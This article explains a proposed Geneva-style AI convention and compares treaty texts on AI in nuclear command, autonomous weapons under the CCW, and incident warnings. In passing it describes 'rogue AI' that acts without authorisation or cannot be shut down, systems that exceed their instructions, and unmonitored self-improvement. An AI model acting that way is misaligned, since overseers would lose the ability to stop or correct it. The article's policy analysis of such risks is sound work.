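# A Geneva-style convention for AI: banning AI-initiated nuclear launches and setting rules for AI in warfare

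## What the convention would cover and the terms it rests on

A Geneva-style convention for artificial intelligence (AI) is a proposed treaty that would set minimum rules for AI in war. States that joined would have to ban AI-initiated launch, meaning the release of a nuclear weapon without a human decision to release it. They would also have to require human oversight of lethal force, including force from weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Finally, they would have to share information about rogue AI, meaning AI systems that take consequential actions their operators did not authorise or cannot stop. No such treaty exists as of December 2026, and web pages that report a signed "Geneva AI Accord" are wrong.

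Experts and campaigners have mostly argued for the convention's parts separately. In July 2026, after a conference at the Vatican, Nobel laureates and other experts issued the Rome Declaration, calling for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, as Clarke reported in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026). In *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a writer on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, urges states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and strictly limit the rest. On warnings, Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing forum with regular meetings and a narrow scope. Their precedent is an existing agreement under which the American and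 Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea.

Jiang, an expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, has proposed nearly everything the convention would cover, but only for the United States and China. He wants the two countries to rule out AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents, as The News International reported in *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026).

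### Why one treaty

All three parts of the convention rest on the principle that a person must be able to decide, refuse or stop. Signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter to governments, gave examples of possible prohibitions in all three areas. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* mentions nuclear launch and AI that no human override can terminate, and eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* includes the use of AI to deploy lethal weapons.

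A further, practical argument is that trouble in one domain can spill into another. Jiang describes a defensive AI that responds automatically to suspicious activity. The other government mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone has worked out what happened. At a Geneva meeting covered in the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, many diplomats and campaigners said that faster combat decisions raise the risk of unintended escalation, and some extended the warning to nuclear weapons. If escalation happens this way, a rule about the launch itself would apply only very late. That is the reason for putting an incident channel, an agreed line through which governments warn or question each other about a dangerous event, in the same treaty as the weapons rules.

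Nikita Gryazin, in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), agrees that governments cannot consider the AI and nuclear arms races separately, but he thinks they need different tools. States can reduce and eventually eliminate nuclear stockpiles, but AI is a general-purpose technology already used in intelligence analysis, military planning and cyber operations.

The parts also have no legal forum in common. Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. Future of Life Institute's *Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2023) points out that the CCW's mandate covers only conventional weapons, so a nuclear ban could not simply go into a new CCW protocol. There was no equivalent forum for AI in nuclear forces, and SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute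 in Stockholm, found that governments had not discussed any framework specific to it. A combined treaty would need a new forum or a wider mandate, and it would probably advance only as fast as governments could agree on its most contested part.

None of the three parts would remove AI from armed forces. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* calls that goal "unachievable" because autopilots, targeting software and intelligence tools already contain forms of AI. It suggests working towards common expectations about acceptable uses, beginning with an understanding that only humans make nuclear launch decisions.

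### What "Geneva-style" means

The name refers to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, the core of international humanitarian law, which limits how states and armed groups fight and protects people who are not fighting. The First protects wounded and sick soldiers on land, the Second protects the wounded, sick and shipwrecked at sea, the Third protects prisoners of war, and the Fourth protects civilians, above all those in enemy hands. Every UN member state has joined the conventions, which oblige states to prosecute the most serious violations.

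The 1949 Geneva Conventions contain almost nothing about weapons, which governments regulate through other treaties. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use of poison gas and germ weapons in war, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans even the possession of chemical arms. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework with five protocols, each for one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers, as Løvold explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). The First Additional Protocol of 1977, which supplements the 1949 Conventions, comes closest to combining rules on protecting people with rules on weapons. It requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from fighters, and states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they adopt it. The United States, India and Israel are not parties to this protocol.

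Popular usage treats different treaties as one body of rules. An article in Kyiv Post, for instance, groups the 1949 Conventions with the older Hague Conventions and the Geneva Protocol as rules that need an update. People who ask for a "Geneva Convention for AI" are borrowing the idea of near-universal minimum rules that hold even between enemies, not a legal design. A weapons treaty is a closer model for the rules on lethal force, and ICRC (2026) has asked states for one, in the form of a new CCW protocol. The duty to share warnings looks more like the crisis hotlines and missile-launch notifications that Gryazin lists among the achievements of nuclear diplomacy.

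### Where AI could enter a nuclear decision

Nuclear command and control is the set of sensors, communications, procedures and people that a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Practice differs between countries, and governments keep much of it secret. The steps below describe the US procedure, which is comparatively well documented, in a crisis where missiles may already be in the air.

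1. Sensor data. Satellites pick up the heat of rocket engines, and radars on the ground later track the objects. AI could sort these signals and flag a launch. It could also search intelligence for signs that an adversary is preparing one.
2. Attack assessment. Officers judge whether the warning is real, how many missiles are coming and where they will land. AI could produce that classification, or a confidence score for it.
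3. Advice. Commanders brief the president on the situation and the possible responses. AI could summarise the evidence, predict how the adversary would react, or draw up the list of options.
4. The leader's decision. The president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. AI would enter here only if a state handed over the choice, for example by arranging for automatic retaliation under conditions fixed in advance.
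5. Authentication. The president confirms his or her identity with a code, and a command centre sends out an encoded order, which launch crews check against codes in their own safes. AI could take over the checking. A faulty or compromised system might also pass on an order that no person had given.
6. Execution. Crews in missile bunkers, submarines and aircraft carry out the order. AI could replace them.

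A ban on AI-initiated launch covers only the last three steps. If software wrongly reports an attack, an AI model drafts the options, and the president picks one, a human has decided to release the weapon and the ban does not apply. The gap is widest under launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an incoming attack but before it lands, because the leader then has little to go on except what the first three steps produced. This gap is also why a commentator in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) complains that the fixation on AI launching weapons crowds out more realistic threats.

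The ban would also be largely preventive. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain*, states do not currently use AI in the command functions themselves.

Drafters could extend the convention to AI used earlier in the decision process. A 2023 American political declaration asked states to keep humans involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. "Informing" covers sensors, assessment and advice. The 2023 Future of Life Institute brief, a review of other people's proposals, includes a graded version that would prohibit fully autonomous systems and automated retaliation, and strictly regulate AI in early warning, attack assessment and generating options.

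Participants in a roundtable at GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, also separated launch from advice, and they distinguished between types of software. They rejected automated launch outright. They would tolerate rules-based software as an aid to decisions if people had other sources to compare it with, but they wanted neural networks kept out of military systems altogether. A rules-based program follows fixed logic and gives the same answer every time. Messmer explains in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) that a neural network learns patterns from data, and that people find it hard to trace how it reached a result. Messmer does not conclude that AI should stay out of early warning. Faster analysis could give leaders more time to think, and a ban that also covered early-warning sensors could take that time away.

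### Approving, interrupting and having no part

Specialists describe the human role in operating a weapon as in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop. With a battery that shields an air base from incoming rockets, the human is in the loop if nothing fires until an operator approves the target. The human is on the loop if the software fires after a short countdown unless the operator presses a stop button. The human is out of the loop if the operator switches the battery on in the morning and has no further part in what it does.

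Approving and interrupting differ when the operator does nothing, whether because she is distracted, confused or out of time. The battery won't fire if it needs her approval, but it will if she can only interrupt it. Likewise, if a system launched a nuclear weapon unless somebody cancelled it, the launch would be AI-initiated, since nobody decided to release the weapon.

Human control means that a person has enough information, time and authority to make, refuse or stop a decision to use force. An officer who has five seconds to accept a red square on a screen is in the loop, because their approval is required, but has very little control. Gryazin's minimum for nuclear decisions is that leaders know which assessments came from AI, can challenge the assumptions and confidence levels behind them, and keep the authority and time to disregard them. Under the stricter standard in the 2023 Future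 of Life Institute brief, people must be central to the choice of target and the time, place and manner of use, as well as to the final order.

For conventional weapons, diplomats have been using a looser phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgment". *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes it as an attempt at compromise between two positions. Some governments demand "meaningful human control" over every use of an autonomous weapon, while others hold that the human involvement the law requires depends on the circumstances. The phrase has won wide support, partly because it leaves the hard cases open. Jiang's worry applies here, because without a shared definition two governments can use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that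 American and Chinese experts had the same difficulty in an unofficial dialogue and saw a need for a joint glossary.

### Autonomous weapons and software that advises

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The battery with the stop button meets this definition because it can attack without anyone touching it.

Diplomats have not settled the wording of the definition. Bruun and colleagues recount that some governments want it to cover only systems that identify, select and engage targets, because without the word "identify" the rules might also cover ordinary guided missiles. Most governments reply that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra word would narrow the rules. Governments also disagree over the word "lethal", since a treaty on lethal systems alone might leave a loophole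 for weapons that injure people or destroy objects. Bruun and colleagues trace these seemingly technical disputes to governments' interest in how many weapons the rules would cover.

A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or courses of action to a human who decides. It may contain the same image-recognition model as an autonomous weapon. The difference is whether a person makes a decision after the software produces its output and before the shot. Most military AI is advisory, Messmer writes, but where software helps pick targets from large volumes of data, the people reviewing its recommendations may lack the time and independence to assess them.

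If the convention's rules applied only to autonomous weapons, they would not cover advisory software, however hastily people approved its recommendations. A duty of human control over all lethal force would cover it, but the drafters would then have to define adequate review, which is much harder than banning a type of weapon.

### How a promise becomes binding

A binding instrument is a treaty that creates legal duties only for its parties. Negotiators first agree on a text. Governments then sign it, which signals that they intend to join and obliges them not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. A state formally accepts the duties by ratifying the treaty, usually after a vote at home. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must approve. The treaty takes effect once enough states have ratified it. The 1949 Geneva Conventions needed two ratifications, a CCW protocol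 needs the consent of twenty states, and the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons needed fifty ratifications.

A political commitment requires none of this. When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, no legislature voted, and either country can drop the position without notice. A writer in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, makes the usual criticism of non-binding principles for autonomous weapons, which is that nobody can enforce them because governments can revoke them. States can leave treaties too, so the difference is one of degree. A party to the 1949 Conventions may withdraw on a year's notice, but a withdrawal announced during a war does not take effect until peace is concluded.

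A US government commission on AI, cited by the Future of Life Institute, argued that joint political pledges to leave nuclear decisions to humans could be stabilising even if nobody could verify them. A state that trusts its rivals not to build risky automated systems has less reason to build its own.

The voting rule can matter as much as the legal form. States in the CCW decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. ICRC (2026) regretted that the CCW's review conference in November 2026 failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and it adopted three resolutions on the subject between 2023 and 2025. Such resolutions are recommendations, but a majority in the Assembly can also convene a conference to write a treaty. States can also negotiate outside the UN, as they did for landmines in 1997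 and cluster munitions in 2008.

A majority of states cannot make the minority join a convention. In 2017, 122 states voted for the text of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has become a party. In December 2026 the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control (95.5 WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, 2026), but the treaty gives them no power to require it.

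## What the proposed texts would forbid and require

None of the main proposals covers all three parts of the convention, and none is a finished treaty. The nuclear rules come from a declaration by Nobel laureates, a think-tank framework and two papers from an unofficial US-Chinese dialogue. The rules on lethal force come from a text that diplomats drafted under the CCW over three years, and from the changes that the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch want in it. The only proposals for AI outside human control are an open letter, one clause in the laureates' declaration and a few suggestions for hotlines.

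### Nuclear weapons

The Rome Declaration, formally the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), sets out the principle that an automated system should never make "the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon". It also calls for a treaty that would prohibit the "reckless integration" of AI into the systems that command, control and launch nuclear weapons, with the stated aim of preserving "meaningful human control".

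The principle is narrow, but what it rules out is clear. The treaty clause extends to earlier stages, because command and control includes sensors and communications, but it is much harder to apply because the laureates do not define "reckless". A government that had spent years testing its warning software would call the integration careful, and its rivals would have no agreed standard for disputing this. The stated aim could provide one, by treating integration as reckless when people lose meaningful control, but the laureates do not define meaningful control either.

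Elsewhere in the declaration, the laureates make requests that are not part of the proposed treaty. They ask nuclear-armed states to lower alert levels, allow more time for decisions and move away from launch on warning. They also ask for "fail-safe reviews", in which a state checks its own nuclear forces for ways that AI could help someone seize or manipulate them. A leader who has to rely on AI-processed warnings would probably benefit more from the extra time than from the launch principle.

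The Future of Life Institute and the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, went into more detail in their framework of February 2025. It grew out of the Normandy P5 Initiative, a series of meetings between experts from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its main rules are:

- States use AI in nuclear command only to support decisions. People control both the initiation and the execution of every nuclear decision, and they assess what the software gives them.
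- If probabilistic AI helps to detect threats, its users have another source of information to compare it with.
- An air gap separates the launch command from the early-warning and decision-support systems, meaning that no data connection runs between them.
- States avoid AI that might start a pre-emptive strike by itself on the basis of a prediction.
- States do not use AI to break into or deceive each other's nuclear systems, for example by planting poisoned training data or attacking crisis communication lines.

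The air gap is the most concrete rule in any of the nuclear proposals because it bans a data connection, while most of the others depend on how well people exercise judgement. Even if warning software were badly wrong, it could not fire anything itself, because a person would have to carry its conclusion across the gap.

The framework suggests voluntary national measures and a joint political declaration by the five countries' leaders rather than a treaty. It also acknowledges that it may be "utopian" to demand any transparency about military algorithms, and that nobody knows whether future algorithms will allow effective human control.

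GCSP's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025), from the same initiative, is stricter about the technology than the framework. It came out two days after the framework and summarises a December 2024 meeting that also informed the framework. It would keep neural networks out of military systems, whereas the framework would accept probabilistic AI in early warning if there is a second source. Most modern pattern-recognition AI is both probabilistic and a neural network, so the two documents conflict on the software a state would be most likely to buy, and there is no single "Normandy position" on early warning. The conveners noted that the experts had disagreed and that the summary was not a consensus document.

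The US-Chinese proposals of September 2026 address a different danger, that AI might attack a nuclear command system rather than make a launch decision. They came from two participants in a dialogue that Brookings, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have convened since 2019. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). She reasoned that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the country under attack might be unable to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered.

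Jiang's red lines overlap with Sisson's but also cover the decision to use nuclear weapons. He would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. Sisson's rule would still let both militaries use AI-enabled cyberattacks, as long as a person starts them. Neither government had publicly endorsed either paper when AsiaOne reported on them.

All of this goes beyond what Washington and Beijing have affirmed. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons and left out AI in the rest of nuclear command. A Jamestown Foundation analysis lists early-warning data as one of many areas where China could add AI while keeping people in the decision process.

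Those places are hard to define in a treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command systems, and a "staggering number" of ordinary military networks and sensors feed into the nuclear ones or could do so. A treaty on "integration" would therefore need a list of systems or a test for which ones count. A treaty on the launch decision would not need either, which is one reason governments find it easier to accept.

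### Lethal force

The Red Cross model would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit. Other autonomous weapons would remain lawful, with restrictions on what they attack, where and for how long.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) offers wording for the ban on targeting people that a treaty could adopt as it stands. It would bar states from developing or using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". It would also bar those whose target profile, the pattern of sensor data they are set to attack, represents a person.

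The Red Cross finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians, or on soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It adds that police might adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort, and that armed groups and criminals might acquire them.

For the second tier, the working paper would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects, unlike these, can gain and lose their status as lawful targets, because it depends on their purpose, use or location. The Red Cross gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to move troops. An attack on the bus may be lawful during the journey but unlawful an hour later, and a weapon given its target profile beforehand could strike after the bus has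 returned to its normal route.

#### The CCW working text

Governments built their own text around the same two tiers but put less into them. A group of governmental experts (GGE) worked on a "rolling text" from 2024. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The definition still covers a weapon if an operator set the target's parameters beforehand, or if someone uses it only to damage objects.

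Most of the prohibitions that follow restate existing law. States may not use autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or that nobody could use lawfully. They also may not direct autonomous weapons at civilians. The most useful prohibition covers weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited", because a commander can check a particular system against it before using that system. The text omits the ban on targeting people. The Red Cross wants its additions so that the text "does not merely restate" existing law.

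The new material is mainly in the section on human judgement and control. It lists measures that states should take:

- Keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing whether its use is legal.
- Limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- Prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission.
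- Make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it destroys or disables itself.
- Confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

Every measure in this list is worded with "should", so even if governments had adopted the December text word for word as a treaty, a state that ignored the measures would have broken only a recommendation. Further recommendations cover testing in realistic conditions, operator training, and legal review when a modification significantly affects how a weapon finds and attacks targets.

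#### What the text lost in 2026

In July 2026 the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft report that no longer contained the restriction to military objects. It did require the weapons' operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The Red Cross regretted the loss of the restriction but called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

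The larger cuts came in the final week of talks. The December text had a clause under which states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. On 3 September the chair removed a later version of this clause from the draft. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already have, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia would have liked the text to address the transfer and diversion of such weapons.

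The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. Delegates discussed it a week later in a meeting recorded in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Brazil's delegate said that the text no longer referred to predictability, reliability and traceability and that its prohibitions were weaker. In particular, he said, it no longer recognised the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Cuba's delegate listed ethical considerations and explainability among the deletions. France's delegate said the text also lacked legal reviews for modified systems and limits on a system's changes to its own mission parameters.

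The definition survived, as did the general application of international humanitarian law, some rules on accountability and a requirement of control and human judgement. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered at the start of the final week, Bonnie Docherty had asked the group to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Afterwards the chair and the American, Brazilian and Singaporean delegates all spoke of "control and human judgment". If that is the adopted phrase, a state could argue that software may exercise the control if a person exercises the judgement. Italy's delegate said that control could be direct or indirect.

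Docherty's other requests were close to those of the Red Cross. She wanted the prohibitions to cover autonomous weapons that target people, and the text to refer to international human rights law, which applies to policing as well as war. She also asked the group to keep its provisions on bias and accountability. But she was willing to leave the additions to later negotiations if governments adopted the draft as it stood or a stronger version. Governments adopted a weaker version and then did not start negotiations. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the CCW's members will keep talking until 2028.

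### AI outside human control

This part of the convention has the least proposed text to draw on. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa unveiled at the UN in 2025, had more than 200 prominent signatories and called for binding safeguards by 2026, according to The Hans India's *World Leaders and AI Pioneers Urge UN to Establish Binding Global AI*. Its supporters have given a ban on AI that people cannot shut down as one example, but governments would have to write the actual rules. Such a ban would limit what a state may build but would not require the state to warn anyone when a system escapes its operators.

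The Rome Declaration has one clause on the subject, and it is preventive. No organisation should start, and no government should permit, "fully-automated recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems develop better AI systems without human involvement, unless someone can monitor and halt the process. The laureates also ask for stronger crisis communications in connection with nuclear weapons, but they do not mention warnings about AI that has got out of control.

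Under the CCW text of December 2025, states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents in which autonomous weapons may have violated international humanitarian law. Because these mechanisms are internal, reports go to the state's own authorities. If an autonomous weapon strayed across a border and crashed in an empty field, the neighbouring state would have no right to a report, and the clause might not apply at all, because the crash might not violate humanitarian law.

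Two of the nuclear proposals come closer to a duty to notify, but they would only give governments a way to communicate, without requiring them to use it. The Future of Life Institute's framework would set up a mechanism for quick communication when an AI system in nuclear command malfunctions, or "in case of any doubt". A government could use Jiang's hotline to explain that its AI had acted by accident or without permission, or to say that it was still investigating.

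A real duty to notify would have to specify what kind of event triggers it, whom the state must tell and how quickly. The framework specifies a trigger, but only for nuclear command. Jiang names the other military as the recipient. None of these proposals sets a deadline, though in a crisis that lasts minutes, most of the duty's value would come from having one.

### Four systems tested against the texts

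The differences in wording are easier to see with particular machines in mind. Suppose that a state owns the following four:

- An automatic retaliation system, which fires nuclear missiles if its sensors detect nuclear explosions on home territory and it has lost contact with the leadership.
- A neural network that classifies missile warnings as real or false and passes the result to officers.
- A language model that drafts strike options for a leader, who then chooses one.
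- A drone with conventional explosives that flies under a pilot's control but, if jamming cuts the radio link, finds and attacks a target by itself.

| Text | Automatic retaliation | Warning classifier | Strike-option drafter | Drone without link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, launch principle | Banned | Allowed | Allowed | Not covered |
| Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, proposed treaty | Banned if it uses AI | Banned if "reckless" | Banned if "reckless" | Not covered |
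| Jiang's red lines, from AsiaOne | Banned if it uses AI | Allowed | Allowed | Not covered |
| Future of Life Institute | Ruled out | Allowed with a second source | Allowed as advice | Not covered |
| GCSP | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out if it uses a neural network |
| GGE on LAWS, December 2025 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Regulated; banned if its effects are unpredictable |
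| Text adopted in September 2026, as delegates described it in United Nations | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Regulated, more loosely |
| ICRC | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Banned if it targets people; otherwise only military objectives by nature |
| Human Rights Watch | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Banned if it targets people; otherwise regulated |

**The automatic retaliation system** is the clearest case, and all the nuclear proposals are aimed at something like it. A government could still argue that the system contains no AI, since a device that checks two conditions and then fires could run on very simple logic. That defence could work against Jiang's red line and the proposed Rome treaty, which both refer to AI. The laureates' launch principle avoids this problem by using the broader phrase "automated system".

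The other defence is that a human did decide, when the leader switched the system on. The word "final" in the launch principle weakens this argument, because the machine makes the last decision before the missiles leave. The framework's requirement that humans control execution as well as initiation also weakens it. The framework's air gap would make the system impossible to build, because the sensors could not be connected to the launch command.

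A narrower rule in the same framework would not cover the system, because the rule concerns AI that might start pre-emptive strikes and the system is for retaliation.

**The warning classifier** would be allowed under every text that covers only the launch decision. The framework would allow it if officers also had another source, such as a radar whose data did not pass through the same software. The GCSP experts' position would exclude it because it is a neural network, regardless of its accuracy or how many other sources the officers have. If the proposed Rome treaty became law, lawyers could argue for years over whether it allows this system.

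**The strike-option drafter** gets nearly the same answers as the classifier, even though it influences the decision differently. A classifier answers one factual question, and events soon prove it right or wrong. The drafter determines which options the leader considers. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-generated menus that neglect more creative responses. The framework's second-source rule covers decision support as well as threat detection, so here it would presumably require a list of options that people had drawn up independently. None of the texts states that a leader must see an option the software did not generate, or that the menu must include waiting.

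**The drone** is outside the scope of the nuclear texts, except for the GCSP experts' general objection to neural networks in military systems. Governments are unlikely to adopt that position because it would also rule out much of the software their armed forces already use.

Under the CCW definition, the drone counts as an autonomous weapon even while the pilot is flying it, because the test is what the system "can" do. The December text would favour a design in which the commander sets the type of target, the search area, the time limit and the number of attacks before take-off. Nobody can send a stop command once the link is gone, so the drone would have to destroy or disable itself when the time ran out. A drone that searched two square kilometres for tanks for ten minutes would probably comply, but one that attacked any moving vehicle until its battery died probably would not, because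 nobody could anticipate what it would hit.

The second drone is harder to challenge under the September text, which, as delegates described it, drops the explicit ban on unpredictable effects and the limit on changing mission parameters during flight. The owner could also argue that programming the drone before take-off counts as indirect control. General humanitarian law still forbids indiscriminate attacks, as it did before the group began its work.

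The Red Cross wording gives the firmest answer because legality depends on what the drone attacks. It would ban any drone whose target profile includes human beings, whether or not the drone has a communications link.

### Is "human control" too vague to bind anyone?

The strongest objection to most of these texts is that governments can agree to human control without agreeing on what it requires. Russia's delegate told the September meeting that human control was important for compliance with the law, but that states should decide for themselves which forms and methods it takes. On that reading, a state would comply whether it required an officer to approve every shot or only to switch the weapon on. Supporters of a treaty also see this problem. Mexico's delegate regretted that the adopted text did not define human judgement and control more clearly, and the experts at the GCSP roundtable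 thought the human element in nuclear decisions needed more work.

Drafters have mostly replied by breaking the idea of meaningful control into specific measures. Human Rights Watch defended the draft paragraph on control because it listed components: oversight through a chain of command, limits on targets, time, space and the number of engagements, human authority over changes to the mission, and a way to deactivate the weapon. The Red Cross likewise insisted on keeping the paragraph's "current level of detail". This answers much of the objection, because an officer who is unsure whether control is "meaningful" can still check whether the weapon has a time limit and can be deactivated.

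It is only a partial answer, since the measures contain no numbers. A limit on duration could mean ten minutes or ten days. Negotiators also found the detail easiest to give up. Panama's delegate complained that the adopted text had lost some of the guidance on applying control in practice, although Brazil's delegate thought a baseline of measures remained.

Another option is to write rules that do not depend on the concept. The Red Cross ban on targeting people does this. Its key phrase is close to the 1997 mine ban treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine as one set off by "the presence, proximity or contact of a person", wording that states have used for almost three decades. The air gap in the nuclear framework is a similar idea. Such rules are clearer but blunter, and governments that want to keep anti-personnel autonomous weapons have a reason to prefer the vaguer language.

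Some delegates would let states' practice settle the meaning. The American delegate proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law to autonomous weapons, and India's delegate suggested a forum where governments could compare how they implement the agreed elements. International humanitarian law already works partly this way. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be "excessive" compared with the military advantage. No treaty gives a figure for "excessive", but armies still train their lawyers to apply the rule. The weakness of relying on practice is that the states with the most autonomous weapons would supply most of it.

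The objection is stronger for nuclear decisions, because none of these drafters has produced a list as detailed as the one for conventional weapons. The proposed Rome treaty doesn't break "meaningful human control" into components. A comparable list would have to specify how many minutes a leader must have to decide, which assessments officers must identify as AI-generated, and who is entitled to tell the leader that the software may be wrong.

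## How the Geneva Conventions are enforced

The Geneva Conventions have no police force or court of their own, so they depend on the warring states' commanders and judges, on pressure from other governments, and on a few outsiders whom the warring states are supposed to let in. An AI convention built on the same model would probably start with the same means of enforcement, so it matters how well they have worked.

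### From 1864 to 1977

Twelve states signed the first Geneva Convention in 1864. It had ten articles and protected wounded soldiers and the people treating them. Governments extended its principles to war at sea in 1899 and adopted a convention on prisoners of war in 1929. In 1949 they rewrote these rules as four conventions and added much fuller protection for civilians. All four share an article that sets minimum rules for civil wars, and these rules bind armed groups as well as states.

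Protocol I of 1977 added rules on how to conduct attacks, mostly for wars between states, and Protocol II added a shorter set for civil wars. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) treats Protocol I as a model for a treaty on autonomous weapons, partly because governments wrote it in response to new technology such as the bomber. Article 48 of Protocol I states a general duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. Article 51 forbids indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks, and Article 57 requires precautions to spare civilians. An AI convention could likewise start with a general duty of human control, followed by specific rules.

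Unlike the 1949 conventions, Protocol I is not universal. More than 170 states have joined it, but the United States, India, Israel, Pakistan and Iran have not. Some of its rules, including distinction, still bind these countries as customary law, meaning practice that states accept as legally required, but its procedures for investigating violations do not. Britain and France joined with declarations that the protocol's new rules do not apply to nuclear weapons. The nuclear part of an AI convention could lose its effect in the same way if the few nuclear-armed states joined with reservations that exclude it.

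### A case with unusually good evidence

On 1 April 2024, Israeli drone strikes in Gaza hit a convoy of World Central Kitchen, an American food charity, and killed seven people: an Australian, a Pole, a Palestinian, a dual citizen of the United States and Canada, and three British security guards. Israel's prime minister accepted the next day that his forces were responsible, according to DFAT's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024), a review for the Australian government. The military called the attack a grave mistake and dismissed two officers.

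No court has decided whether the strike was a war crime. But nobody disputes who fired, and the victims' governments include some of Israel's closest partners. Investigators have much less to work with after most attacks on civilians, so this case is a fairly easy test of the enforcement system.

### Pressure from other governments

Article 1 of each convention commits states "to respect and to ensure respect" for it in all circumstances. Respecting it means controlling one's own forces. The Red Cross and many governments read "ensure respect" as a duty to influence other countries too, for instance by withholding weapons. The United States rejects that reading. The article lists no required steps, and no institution decides whether a state has done enough.

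Governments responded to the convoy case mostly with protest. Ynet's *Australia summons Israeli ambassador over aid worker death in 2024 Gaza airstrike* (2026) reported that Israel's military said in August 2026 that a preliminary fact-finding procedure had given it no basis to investigate the killings. Australia and Poland each summoned Israel's ambassador, and Britain and Canada criticised the decision. Governments can go further by restricting arms exports. In September 2024 Britain suspended about 30 of its 350 arms export licences for Israel because of the risk of serious violations in Gaza, although it exempted most parts for F-35 fighter jets.

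An AI convention could set suppliers' duties in advance. Armies that buy AI often keep needing software updates, cloud computing and replacement chips, so a supplier may have more leverage after the sale than a country that sold rifles. The treaty would need to define what triggers these duties, such as a finding that a state had removed the stop mechanism from its autonomous weapons, and someone other than the supplier would have to make that finding.

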